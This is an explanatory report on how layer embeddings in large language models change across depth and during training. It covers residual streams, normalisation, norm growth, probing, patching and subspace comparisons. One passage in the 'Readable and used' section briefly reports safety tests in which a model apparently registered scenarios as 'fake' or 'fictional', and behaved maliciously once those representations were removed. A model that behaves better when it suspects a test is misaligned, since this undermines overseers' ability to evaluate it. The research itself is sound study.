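# How layer embeddings change across depth and during training in large language models

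## What is a layer embedding, and in what sense can it move?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Almost all current models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer splits the text into tokens, represents each token position by a vector, a list of several hundred to many thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that each alter them. A layer embedding is the vector for one token position after a given layer. Researchers also call it a hidden state or an activation.

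Layer embeddings change on two very different time scales. As a model processes a sentence, each layer changes the vector at each position. Training changes the network's weights over weeks or months, so the same sentence later produces a different series of vectors. Researchers measure both changes to find out where in the network a model handles grammar, facts or the choice of the next word, and whether that place stays the same as the model learns. People tend to call all of this movement, though the changes have little to do with each other.

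### One sentence through the model

GPT-3 and most later language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position can use information from itself and earlier positions but not from later ones. If the fragment "The kettle is" is split into three tokens, the model starts by looking up three rows in its embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in its vocabulary. Older designs also add a second vector that marks the position. The resulting vectors are the input embeddings, h(0). At this point, the vector at "is" contains no information about the kettle. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model with no layers could only learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

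A layer has two parts. The first, attention, consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a set of weights over the available positions, forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the vector at the current one. The second part, a small feed-forward network known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, the step from one layer embedding to the next is

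h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to the old vector without overwriting it. *ARLoop* (2026) writes the equation out over all layers, which shows that h(l) is the input embedding plus the output of every attention and MLP step so far, each with a coefficient of exactly one. This running sum at one token position is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues prefer that name to "embedding" because some of the stream's dimensions at one position are often dedicated to information about other tokens. The term "layer embedding" can mislead for the same reason. After layer 20, the vector at "is" represents whatever the model has gathered at that position, and perhaps little about the word "is".

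Sums of this kind tend to grow, so the model rescales them before each step. Layer normalisation turns a vector v into γ(v − μ)/σ + β, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of v, and γ and β are learned. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compare two places for it. The original transformer normalises the sum itself after every addition (post-norm). The pre-norm design normalises a copy, feeds the copy to attention or the MLP, and adds the output to the stream, which stays as it was:

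a = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a))

h(l+1) = h(l) + a + m

Pre-norm is now the usual choice. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) treats post-norm as superseded and describes a newer arrangement, peri-norm, that normalises both the input and the output of each step. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, points out that normalisation never acts on the stream itself in a pre-norm model. Subtracting h(l) from h(l+1) therefore gives exactly what the layer added, which is not true in a post-norm model.

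After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. A good model gives "boiling" one of the highest probabilities at the position of "is".

### A worked example

In a simplified model with two layers and vectors of three numbers, the token "is" starts with the input embedding (1, 0, 0). In layer 1, attention adds (0, 1, 0) and the MLP adds nothing. In layer 2, attention adds (0, 0, 1) and the MLP adds (0, 1, 0). The vector goes from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0) after layer 1 and (1, 2, 1) after layer 2.

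The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their norms. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the scores, we assume a vocabulary of two invented words, "blick", with the unembedding row (1, 0, 0), and "dax", with (0, 1, 0). We also assume that the final normalisation simply divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, as many recent models do.

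| After | Vector | Norm | Cosine with previous vector | Score of "blick" | Score of "dax" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | | 1.73 | 0.00 |
| Layer 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Layer 2 | (1, 2, 1) | 2.45 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The model computes only the bottom pair of scores. The upper rows come from applying the final steps to earlier vectors, which is the simplest form of what researchers call a lens. In a real model, the resulting scores may or may not be meaningful.

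Layer 2 adds a longer vector than layer 1 does (1.41 against 1.00) but turns the stream less, by 30 degrees instead of 45. The two updates are the same size relative to the vectors they are added to, but the second points partly along the stream's existing direction. How much a layer changes the vector can therefore be measured in at least two ways, by length and by angle. Together, the two moderate turns reduce the cosine between the first and last vectors to 0.41.

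No layer changes the first entry, which stays at 1, but the score of "blick" falls from 1.73 to 0.71 because the final normalisation divides by an ever larger number. The same thing happens in full-sized models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how the size of the vector grows with depth in pre-norm models, so each layer's share of it shrinks. The developers of the Kimi models call this effect dilution.

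Elhage and colleagues show that in their simplified transformer, rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, doesn't change the model's behaviour. Such a rotation would change the raw entries but none of the norms or cosines in the table, which is another advantage of using them.

### Models without a single running sum

Some of the largest open models of 2026 have altered the update equation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the stream by several parallel ones, which form the rows of a matrix X:

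X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l))

Here F is the attention or MLP step, A blends the streams into one input for F, C distributes F's output over the streams, and B mixes the streams with each other as they bypass F. The entries of B are non-negative and each row and column sums to one, which prevents the mixing from amplifying the signal.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller model of its series, which has 43 layers and four streams of 4,096 numbers each. The streams begin as identical copies but separate quickly. From layer 1 onwards the average cosine between them is about 0.40, so recording only one stream misses much of what the others hold. The streams mix mainly in the first half of the network. Switching the mixing off in layers 22 to 42 raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 1.9%,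 while switching it off in layers 0 to 21 raised it by 41%. Each stream therefore behaves nearly like an ordinary running sum in the upper half of this model, but not in the lower half.

Kimi K3 departs further from uniform accumulation by selectively retrieving the representations of earlier layers, through a mechanism called attention residuals (Kimi, 2026). *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the general form, in which the input to each step is a weighted mixture of the input embedding and earlier outputs, with weights that the model computes anew each time. A version with less overhead sums outputs within a block of layers and applies the weights only between blocks. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use, for a small but consistent gain. Subtracting successive layer embeddings no longer isolates one layer's contribution,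 because the two vectors can differ due to a shift in the mixture weights even when the step between them added nothing of note.

### Drift, transfer and migration

The change from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 2, 1) in the example is drift, meaning that the layer embedding at one token position changes with depth within one forward pass. The model's weights stay fixed, so one sentence and one trained model are enough to observe it.

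Attention, by contrast, transfers information between positions. For the vector at "is" to favour "boiling", something about the kettle has to reach it from the position before. As Elhage and colleagues describe it, a head multiplies the vector at each source position by one matrix, sums the products according to its attention weights, multiplies the sum by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the destination. The attention weights determine where the information comes from, and the two matrices determine what the head copies and how it writes it. The vector at "kettle" keeps the information that is copied from it. This copying complicates graphs of depth. If a fact about the kettle is present at "kettle" from layer 3 but at "is" only from layer 9, a curve drawn for the last position alone will suggest that the model works the fact out at layer 9, when it had already done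 so at "kettle" by layer 3.

Migration is a change during training in the layer at which a property can first be read from the embeddings. Suppose that halfway through training, the layer embeddings after layer 9 are the earliest from which researchers can tell whether the subject of a sentence is singular. If they can tell after layer 5 by the end of training, the property has migrated. Training changed the weights, and lower layers came to do what higher ones had done. No vector moved from layer 9 to layer 5, since signals within a forward pass run only from lower layers to higher ones. A claim of migration therefore compares two copies of the model from different points in training, each with its own drift and transfers between positions.

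This report uses "migration" only for a change, over training, in the layers at which a model represents or uses something. Layer embeddings can change during training without migration. For example, they could all rotate together, which would leave every property at the same depth. It is also not migration when a model starts to represent a property that it had not represented at any layer before.

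### The instruments

A probe is a small classifier, often a single linear map, that researchers train to predict some property of the text from layer embeddings while the language model's weights stay fixed. They usually train one probe per layer and plot its accuracy against depth. In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) used probes this way to study which layers acquire which knowledge. Since a probe learns from labelled examples, some of its accuracy may come from its own training rather than from the embeddings, so careful studies compare it with a probe trained on meaningless labels.

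In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "The kettle is" (clean) and "The window is" (corrupted), and inserts a layer embedding from one run at the same place in the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. Putting a clean vector into the corrupted run tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour, while putting a corrupted vector into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary. In an ordinary transformer, replacing the vectors at every position after some layer reproduces the rest of the other run, because later layers receive no other input. The informative patches are therefore narrower, at one position or one attention head.

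A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild a layer embedding from a few entries of a large dictionary. It approximates the embedding h by b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector, the d's are the dictionary's learned directions, and nearly all the f's are zero for any given token. Each direction is a feature and, if the method works, stands for a property that a person can recognise. Lerner, Balcells and colleagues, in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, note that researchers typically define these dictionaries separately for each layer, so a feature at layer 8 has no labelled counterpart at layer 9. They matched features between neighbouring layers by their statistics and found that many pass through from the previous layer, while some become more specialised.

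Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two whole sets of vectors for the same inputs, for instance from two layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced it for neural networks. Put one set into the rows of a matrix X and the other into the rows of Y, and subtract from every column its mean. The linear version, which Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, apply to language models, is

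CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For vectors with a single entry this is just the squared correlation. The score runs from 0 to 1, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists what leaves it unchanged: rotating either set, or multiplying it by a constant. CKA can therefore compare separately trained models whose coordinates have nothing to do with each other. It is blind to some kinds of drift for the same reason. A layer that turned every vector through a right angle (possible in any even number of dimensions) would have a CKA of 1 with the layer before it and a cosine of 0. Neither measure gives the number of directions over which a set of vectors spreads, its effective dimension, or the number of coordinates that describe it locally, its intrinsic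 dimension.

Studying training also requires checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. The Pythia series comprises transformers of eight sizes, each trained separately on two versions of the same English text collection, with the data in the same order for every size. According to Diehl Martinez and colleagues, training took 143,000 steps, and the public can download 154 checkpoints per model, from step 0, from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and from every thousandth step. The smallest model has 6 layers and vectors of 512 numbers, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. Layer 6 is the last layer of the smaller model but less than a fifth of the way up the larger one, so comparisons use relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes intermediate checkpoints of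 its OLMo models.

### Readable and used

A property is readable at a layer if a probe or some other decoder can recover it from the layer embeddings there. The model uses the property at that layer if a component of the layer takes it as input and the output depends on this. A property can be readable without being used. In the three-number model, suppose the last entry after layer 2 is 1 whenever the text is about kitchens and 0 otherwise. A probe can read this perfectly, but neither "blick" nor "dax" gives that entry any weight. Setting it to zero changes their scores from 0.71 and 1.41 to 0.77 and 1.55, only because the normalisation then divides by a smaller number, and "dax" still scores higher.

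In real models the additive stream makes such cases likely. Elhage and colleagues stress that what a layer writes persists until another layer removes it, although they saw hints that some neurons and heads do remove information by writing the negative of what they read. Later layers can also read directly what a much earlier layer wrote. If layer 3 writes a property and layer 30 reads it, a probe may be able to detect the property at every layer from 3 to 30, even if the layers between do nothing with it. High probe accuracy across the middle layers therefore does not show where the model processes the property. A linear probe can also miss a property that the model uses but stores in a form that is not linearly readable.

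Interventions give better evidence of whether a model uses a representation. Zhao and colleagues found that the mixing between DeepSeek's streams varies from token to token. Freezing each of the early mixers at its average raised perplexity by only 0.2%, so the model hardly depends on that variation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes representations that did affect a model's behaviour. During some safety tests, the researchers used a lens to read words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the model's middle layers. When they removed those representations, the model could show malicious behaviour that it had not shown before. Removing or patching a vector after layer 20 can show that a later component relies on it, but not whether that component is in layer 21 or layer 40.

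## How much does each layer change a token's vector?

A pre-norm layer rescales its input before using it, so the vector's direction matters far more to later layers than its length. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out, a single entry can grow very large without much altering what the next layer computes. An update therefore affects later layers mostly by turning the vector, and the angle of that turn depends on how long the vector already is.

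An update of a given size turns the stream less in later layers, where the stream is longer. Suppose a layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to the stream. If the stream has length 2, it turns by 27 degrees (the angle whose tangent is 1/2). If it has length 10, it turns by only 6 degrees, and the update would need length 5 to turn it by 27.

Simply adding updates together could produce vectors of these lengths. The sum of k mutually perpendicular updates of length 1 has length √k, which is 2 after four updates and 10 after a hundred. *ResiDual* (2023) derives that, for random updates of equal size, the change in the normalised vector shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so an extra layer on top of a deep pre-norm model has little effect on the output. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) also derives a variance that grows only linearly with the number of layers, but trained models behave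 differently.

### Exponential growth

In 2023, researchers ran dozens of prompts through GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers, and recorded the norm of the vector at each position after each layer. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer, or nearly fivefold in total. They also found long stretches of exponential growth in most of the other open models they tried, including the OPT family and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and Pythia families. In the smallest GPT-2 models, the norm grew even faster than exponentially. In some of EleutherAI's models, it fell in the last two layers.

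Exponential growth means that the updates get longer along with the stream, so the assumption of equal-sized updates fails. The growth rate alone does not determine how far each update turns the stream. To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, a perpendicular update would have to be 30% as long as the stream, and would turn it by 17 degrees at every depth. An update pointing exactly along the stream would need only 4.5% of its length and would not turn it. GPT2-XL's updates seem to lie between these two cases, since perpendicular updates of the lengths observed there would produce too little growth.

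The researchers' favoured explanation was that normalisation makes old content hard to cancel but easy to outweigh. Suppose a layer's weights are tuned to erase a feature that makes up 0.3 of the normalised vector. If a token's vector has length 10, the layer must write −3 along that feature. If the vector has length 14, the layer must write −4.2, but its normalised input is the same, so it writes −3 again and leaves 1.2 behind. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes a related point, that a layer can match the norm only on average across tokens. Layers don't need to match the norm to outweigh old content. If every layer writes a little more than the one before, content from layer 5 that no later layer reinforces has about a fifth of its original share of the vector by layer 41.

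The first position in GPT2-XL, which holds a marker for the start of the text, is an exception. Its norm grows very fast in the early layers and then follows a U-shaped curve, as do the norms at padding positions. (Such outlier tokens come up again in the section on geometry.) The proposed reason is that the first position receives nothing from other positions, so its vector is always the same and the model can learn an update that exactly cancels old content. This fits the general explanation but is hardly an independent test of it.

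Measurements suggest that the weights contribute to this growth. The matrices through which attention heads copy information grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. MLP outputs also grow exponentially from layer 30 to layer 43 when the inputs are random and have the same size at every layer. This MLP test is rough, because random inputs activate about four times as many neurons as real text does and produce much larger outputs.

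Critics objected that none of this shows why a model would benefit from a growing norm, and the researchers agreed that they had only a guess. Another critic thought exponential growth was unsurprising in any system that repeats similar steps, for the same reason that gradients vanish or explode in deep networks. The reply was that vanishing gradients mainly affect post-norm models, while in a pre-norm model every layer's output goes directly into the stream. The critic had predicted that norms would shrink in post-norm models, but came to doubt that this was a fair test because the normalisation constants fix the norm there. A more mundane suggestion was that gradient descent simply changes the last layers most. Its author offered a toy simulation but conceded that the resulting curve was not exponential.

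Developers often exempt γ, the learned gain in the normalisation step, from weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. A model can therefore amplify a layer's input without incurring the penalty. This weakens one argument that growth is useful, namely that weight decay would otherwise keep the weights small. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) examined γ in 16 open models from nine families and found that it grows with depth, most clearly in the normalisation before the MLP. In Llama 2 7B, about 99% of γ's entries follow nearly the same rising curve, while the remaining 1% make the vector of gains rotate from layer to layer.

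Srivastava and Kanan interpret this pattern as a code for the layer's position in the network. This is hard to establish from the weights alone, because γ would also rise if later layers just had to write longer vectors. Their experiments provide better evidence on whether growth is harmful. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) takes the usual view that growing variance pushes deep layers towards passing their input on unchanged, and reports that layers do less useful work in deeper models. One remedy, Layer-Norm Scaling, divides the normalised input of layer l by √(l+1). Srivastava and Kanan instead gave all layers a shared γ, scaled and rotated by a simple function of depth, at the input and output of each attention and MLP step. At 1.3 billion parameters, their model reached the same loss as an ordinary pre-norm model with an estimated 3.4 times less compute,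 although the variance of its residual stream was 4 to 100 times larger. At least in models of this size, large norms are evidently compatible with good training when each layer's inputs and outputs are adjusted to them.

### Layers that amplify the same directions

Growth could also come from successive layers acting on the same directions. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, tested for this in more than 30 open models. They approximated each layer by its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the layer's update changes when its input changes slightly. This Jacobian covers only the update, not the old vector to which the layer adds it.

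A singular value decomposition splits the Jacobian into J = U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the corresponding output directions, and the diagonal entries of S, the singular values, say how strongly the layer stretches each one. Two layers are coupled if their strongest directions coincide. To measure this, Aubry and colleagues take the K strongest directions U′ and V′ of one layer and apply them to the Jacobian of another:

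A = U′ᵀ J V′

coupling = 1 − ‖A − S‖ / (s₁ + … + s_K)

Here S contains only the K largest singular values of J, s₁ to s_K. If both layers have the same directions in the same order, A equals S and the coupling is 1. Suppose instead that J stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, while the other layer has the same two directions but stretches the second more. A then has 1 and 3 on its diagonal where S has 3 and 1, and the coupling is 0.29.

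The trained models showed coupling between layers and the untrained ones did not. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, coupling increased throughout training and became strongest between neighbouring layers. Across models, average coupling accounted for about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores (R² = 0.8) and correlated with them more closely than parameter count, number of layers or vector size did. However, longer training raised both coupling and accuracy in the Pythia models, and nobody has shown that increasing coupling alone would improve a model.

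Aubry and colleagues also measured how straight a vector's path is. Their line-shape score rescales every step to length 1 and divides the number of steps by the distance from start to finish. A straight path scores 1, and 32 mutually perpendicular steps score √32, or about 5.7. The average was 6.54 in untrained models and 4.25 in trained ones. Training straightens the path only modestly. With 32 layers, an average cosine of 0.025 between pairs of steps is enough for a score of 4.25. Training also changes the spacing of the vectors, from roughly equal steps to exponential growth in most trained models.

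In theory, coupling could produce both effects. If every layer had the same Jacobian and its input and output directions matched, each layer would multiply the component along direction j by 1 + s_j. For example, a vector that starts with equal components along two directions, with s = 0.2 and s = 0, would grow in length by almost 20% per layer and point within 1.5 degrees of the first direction after 20 layers.

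Normalisation makes this derivation doubtful. The derivation assumes that the update is the Jacobian times the vector, so doubling the vector would double the update. In a pre-norm layer, doubling the vector leaves the update almost unchanged. The coupling is well documented, but this linear model isn't enough to show that it leads to exponential growth.

### One vector's path through Llama 3.1 8B

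Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, followed the vector at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded it at 64 points, before every attention step and every MLP step. The updates between these points got longer with depth, most steeply in the last third of the model. But later updates turned the vector less, as the cosine between successive vectors also rose. Attention changed the vector less than the MLPs did.

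Individual entries of the vector correlated strongly from one point to the next, with coefficients starting above 0.8. Some correlation is expected because each step adds to the existing entries, but Fernando and Guitchounts found the result surprising because the stream's coordinate axes have no special meaning.

They then displaced the vector to see whether it would return to its usual path. They laid a grid over the plane spanned by the two directions along which the vectors vary most, and replaced the vector at layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31 with one rebuilt from a point on the grid. According to the preprint, vectors displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered fairly well, those displaced at layer 0 often ended up far from the usual path, and those displaced at layer 31 did worse still. In Fernando and Guitchounts' conference abstract of the same year, however, vectors displaced at layers 0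 and 7 were pulled back, and those displaced later moved in an orderly way but not towards their original positions.

The abstract calls the result preliminary, and the displacement experiment used a single short prompt. Layer 31 is the last layer, so there was hardly any network left in which a vector could recover. Even a clear return would not require an error-correcting mechanism, because long updates from later layers would outweigh an early displacement. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) models what attention brings from other positions as an outside input to the vector's path. If those positions are undisturbed, this input could also push the vector back towards its usual path.

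### The vector that all tokens share

The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers is very high in many models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports values often close to 1 in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, and attributes them to anisotropy, meaning that the vectors of all tokens tend to point in a similar direction. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each layer embedding as μ + ε, where μ is the same for every token at that layer and ε varies by token. If μ is much longer than ε, even unrelated tokens have a cosine similarity near 1.

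If vectors lie at a typical distance d from μ, in unrelated directions, the cosine between two of them is about ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + d²), which gives an estimate of the effect's size. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives the necessary figures for the average vectors of different token types. In GPT-2, the length of μ rises from 35 to 379 across the layers. The distance d is about 0.8 times that length in the early and middle layers and 0.3 times at the last, which implies cosines of about 0.61 and 0.92 between unrelated types. In Gemma-2, the length of μ rises from 25 to 424. In the deeper layers, d is 0.6 to 0.7 times that length, which implies cosines of around 0.7.

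A shared vector can also hide how much a layer changes a token's vector. Suppose μ is (10, 0, 0) after one layer and (20, 0, 0) after the next, and one token's vector goes from (10, 1, 0) to (20, 0, 1). The cosine between the two is 0.99, although the layer has replaced everything that distinguished this token from the others. Subtracting each layer's mean leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0. Fernando and Guitchounts calculated their cosines without subtracting the mean, so some of the increase in cosine they found with depth may come from a growing shared vector.

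The same problem affects comparisons between an update and the stream. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) interprets a cosine near zero between the two as the layer writing something new, a negative cosine as erasure, and a positive cosine as amplification. Where μ dominates the stream, a positive cosine may only mean that the layer lengthens μ.

After centring (subtracting the mean), an average cosine near zero does not show that vectors are evenly spread around the mean. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that centring reduced the average cosine between the centres of clusters of activations in layer 6 of Pythia-160m from 0.362 to 0.002. But *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if K vectors have equal lengths after their own mean is subtracted, their average cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1), however they are arranged. For 100 vectors, that is about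 −0.01. Only the cosines of individual pairs, or their distribution, can reveal any structure.

Centring improves some comparisons and worsens others. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which relates the similarity of words in layer embeddings to their similarity in the models' behaviour, found a better average fit with centring (R² of 0.587 against 0.503). *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's representations of demographic groups with survey data. At layer 17, centring raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301. But it lowered the correlation among groups of the same type, such as combinations of age and political party, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. The paper kept the uncentred vectors because its analysis depended on distinguishing groups within a type.

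## Do different layers represent things in different spaces?

Two layers could have "different spaces" because their vectors have different means, or because their vectors vary around those means in different directions. The mean, which is the component all tokens share, changes from layer to layer, so two layers can look very different even if they distinguish tokens in the same way. Suppose a probe at layer 10 detects grammatical number using one direction in the residual stream. If only the mean has changed by layer 20, the probe's score shifts by the same amount for every token, and adjusting the threshold corrects for this. If the directions of variation have changed, the probe may not work at all.

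### Telling layers apart by their vectors

In 2024, researchers tested whether each layer's embeddings occupy their own subspace, a flat region with fewer dimensions than the whole space. They doubted the simplest lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to earlier layers, because training fits that matrix only to the last layer. If earlier layers use other subspaces, the resulting scores might be meaningless.

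They began with GPT-2, whose smallest version has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. They cut 400 texts to 50 tokens each and recorded the vector at every position and layer, which gave 260,000 vectors, including the input embeddings. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and they plotted each vector's position along the first two. The last layer initially lay far from the others because its vectors are much longer. After they normalised the vectors, the layers formed an orderly sequence, each slightly displaced from the one before.

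Two other methods, t-SNE and UMAP, focus on keeping each vector near its closest neighbours and less on preserving large distances. The t-SNE plot was cluttered but showed some trend, while the UMAP plot had no useful order. The researchers kept PCA because it gave the picture they had hoped for, which is a weak reason, but PCA is also better for showing large-scale displacement. With the input embeddings included, the layers of GPT-2 seemed to form a ring. The researchers suspected this was because GPT-2 uses one matrix both to look up tokens and to score them at the end. But GPT-2 XL also uses one matrix for both, and its plot had no ring.

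A linear classifier trained to identify which layer a vector came from was right up to 92% of the time on GPT-2, where there were 13 possible answers. On GPT-2 XL, with 49 possible answers, it was right about 60% of the time, while random guessing would be right about 2% of the time. Accuracy rose with more training vectors and with longer texts.

Follow-up tests used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. The classifier was 83% accurate on this model. No single entry of the vector contributed more than about 1% to the decision, and masking the four most prominent entries lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Scaling all vectors to length 1 reduced accuracy to 64%, so the classifier had relied partly on the growth in norms. A classifier trained on film reviews was only 66% accurate on news articles. The researchers concluded that they had more or less proved that different layers occupy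 different subspaces, and said that a test on a larger, more varied set of 5,000 texts confirmed their results.

### What high accuracy implies

The conclusion does not follow, because a linear classifier of this kind responds to differences between means. Suppose there are K layers to choose from. Softmax regression gives layer k the score w_k·h + b_k, converts the scores into probabilities, and adjusts the weights to minimise the average of −log(probability of the correct layer). If all weights are zero, every layer gets probability 1/K. Each token supplies one vector per layer, so the layers are equally common, and the gradient at that point is

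gradient for w_k = (μ̄ − μ_k) / K

where μ_k is the mean vector of layer k and μ̄ is the mean over all layers. The gradient for b_k is zero. If all layers have the same mean, the whole gradient vanishes. Since the loss is convex, no other weights can do better, and the best classifier assigns 1/K to every layer whatever directions the vectors vary in. Least-squares regression on the layer labels has the same property. (A boundary chosen by some other rule could still beat chance, for example if one layer's vectors were more widely spread than another's.)

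For example, suppose one cloud consists of points (1, y) and another of points (2, y), with y drawn from the same range in both. A boundary at 1.5 on the horizontal axis separates the clouds perfectly, but both vary only vertically. Centring each cloud puts them on the same line and makes them indistinguishable. Even before centring, when they lie on different parallel lines, a direction that separates points within one cloud separates them equally well within the other. Conversely, the clouds (x, 0) and (0, y), both centred on the origin, vary at right angles to each other, but softmax regression cannot separate them.

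Layers can be told apart with high accuracy even if each entry shifts only slightly, as long as many entries shift. GPT-2 medium has vectors of 1,024 numbers. If the means of two layers differed by a tenth of a standard deviation in every entry, and the entries varied independently, the means of the full vectors would be 3.2 standard deviations apart, enough to tell the two layers apart 95% of the time. A shift spread this widely would also explain why masking four entries made almost no difference.

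Equalising the norms does not remove the shift, and the classifier's success afterwards does not show that the mean has changed direction. Based on the figures for GPT-2 in *Attention Mean Fields*, scaling to length 1 would leave a component along the mean of about 0.78 in the early and middle layers and 0.96 at the last. The classifier could use this difference even if the mean pointed the same way in every layer. The researchers also tested the classifier on random vectors with each layer's distribution of norms, and it failed. These vectors presumably had no common direction, so the classifier would be expected to fail on them if it relied on the means.

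The PCA plots have a similar weakness. When vectors from all layers are pooled, their total variance is the average variance within layers plus the variance of the layer means. If the means are far enough apart, the first components will follow the line of means, and the plot will show the layers in an orderly sequence even if every layer varies in the same directions.

### Comparing directions of variation

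A better test subtracts each layer's own mean, finds the principal directions of what remains, and compares these between layers. Two subspaces of k dimensions have k principal angles between them. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any in the other, and the rest follow in the same way among the directions left over. The overlap is

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_k) / k

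It is 1 for the two parallel clouds, 0 for the two at right angles, and 0.5 for lines that meet at 45 degrees.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, made this comparison in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt gave several descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the word described (such as "Earth's natural satellite → moon"), and ended with a new description and an arrow. They recorded the vector at this last arrow for a large set of everyday objects and kept enough directions at each layer to cover 95% of the variance. The spaces spanned by these directions overlapped little between layers up to about layers 36–40, after which the overlap was consistently high.

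The number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variance rose sharply at about the same depth. Larger subspaces overlap more by chance. Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/d. Here d was 8,192, and k could not exceed 1,854, the number of objects in the database, so the expected chance overlap was at most 0.23. The extra dimensions alone would therefore not produce a high overlap.

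The low overlap in the early layers is harder to interpret. Every prompt ends with the same arrow, so the input embedding at that position is identical for all objects, and subtracting the mean leaves zero. Any variation in the next layers comes from information that attention has brought in from earlier tokens. New directions may appear there because new information is arriving, rather than because the model is re-expressing old information in new coordinates. Vectors at the positions of the described objects could behave quite differently.

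Xu and colleagues also looked for a single arrangement of the objects that a separate linear map could recover from each of the middle to late layers. The fit was nearly perfect, and the maps were most alike in neighbouring layers, so the relations between objects stayed the same while the directions encoding them changed gradually with depth. A good fit is weak evidence on its own, because a linear map from thousands of entries has many ways to fit fewer than 2,000 objects. They used a permutation test to limit the number of dimensions, and their interventions are stronger evidence.

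In one experiment, the researchers corrupted the descriptions in the example pairs and then restored only the part of the vector that lay in the shared subspace. At about layer 40, this recovered 91% of the lost log-probability of the correct word, far more than with a random subspace of the same size. When they corrupted the final description instead, recovery peaked at 98% around layer 42 and was still 82% at layer 78. Deleting the same part of the vector lowered the log-probability by more than 1 at some layers (dividing the probability by at least 2.7), but the model did not fail completely. The effects were weaker in smaller models.

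So the upper half of this model seems to work largely in one subspace that rotates slowly from layer to layer, at least at the position where it predicts the next word. Other evidence points to gradual change too. Tuned and Jacobian lenses have to translate between the coordinates of different layers, but many models tolerate swapping neighbouring middle layers.

### One dictionary for every layer

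Two layers can have an overlap of 1 even if every feature changes direction between them, because rotating all vectors within their subspace leaves the overlap unchanged. Sparse autoencoders make it possible to compare individual features. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single sparse autoencoder on the vectors from all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. Each feature it learns is one fixed direction that can be active at any layer.

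After each layer's mean is subtracted, the vectors at the same token in neighbouring layers are still fairly similar, and more so in larger Pythia models. This is some evidence against separate spaces, because vectors that had moved into unrelated directions would not stay similar after centring.

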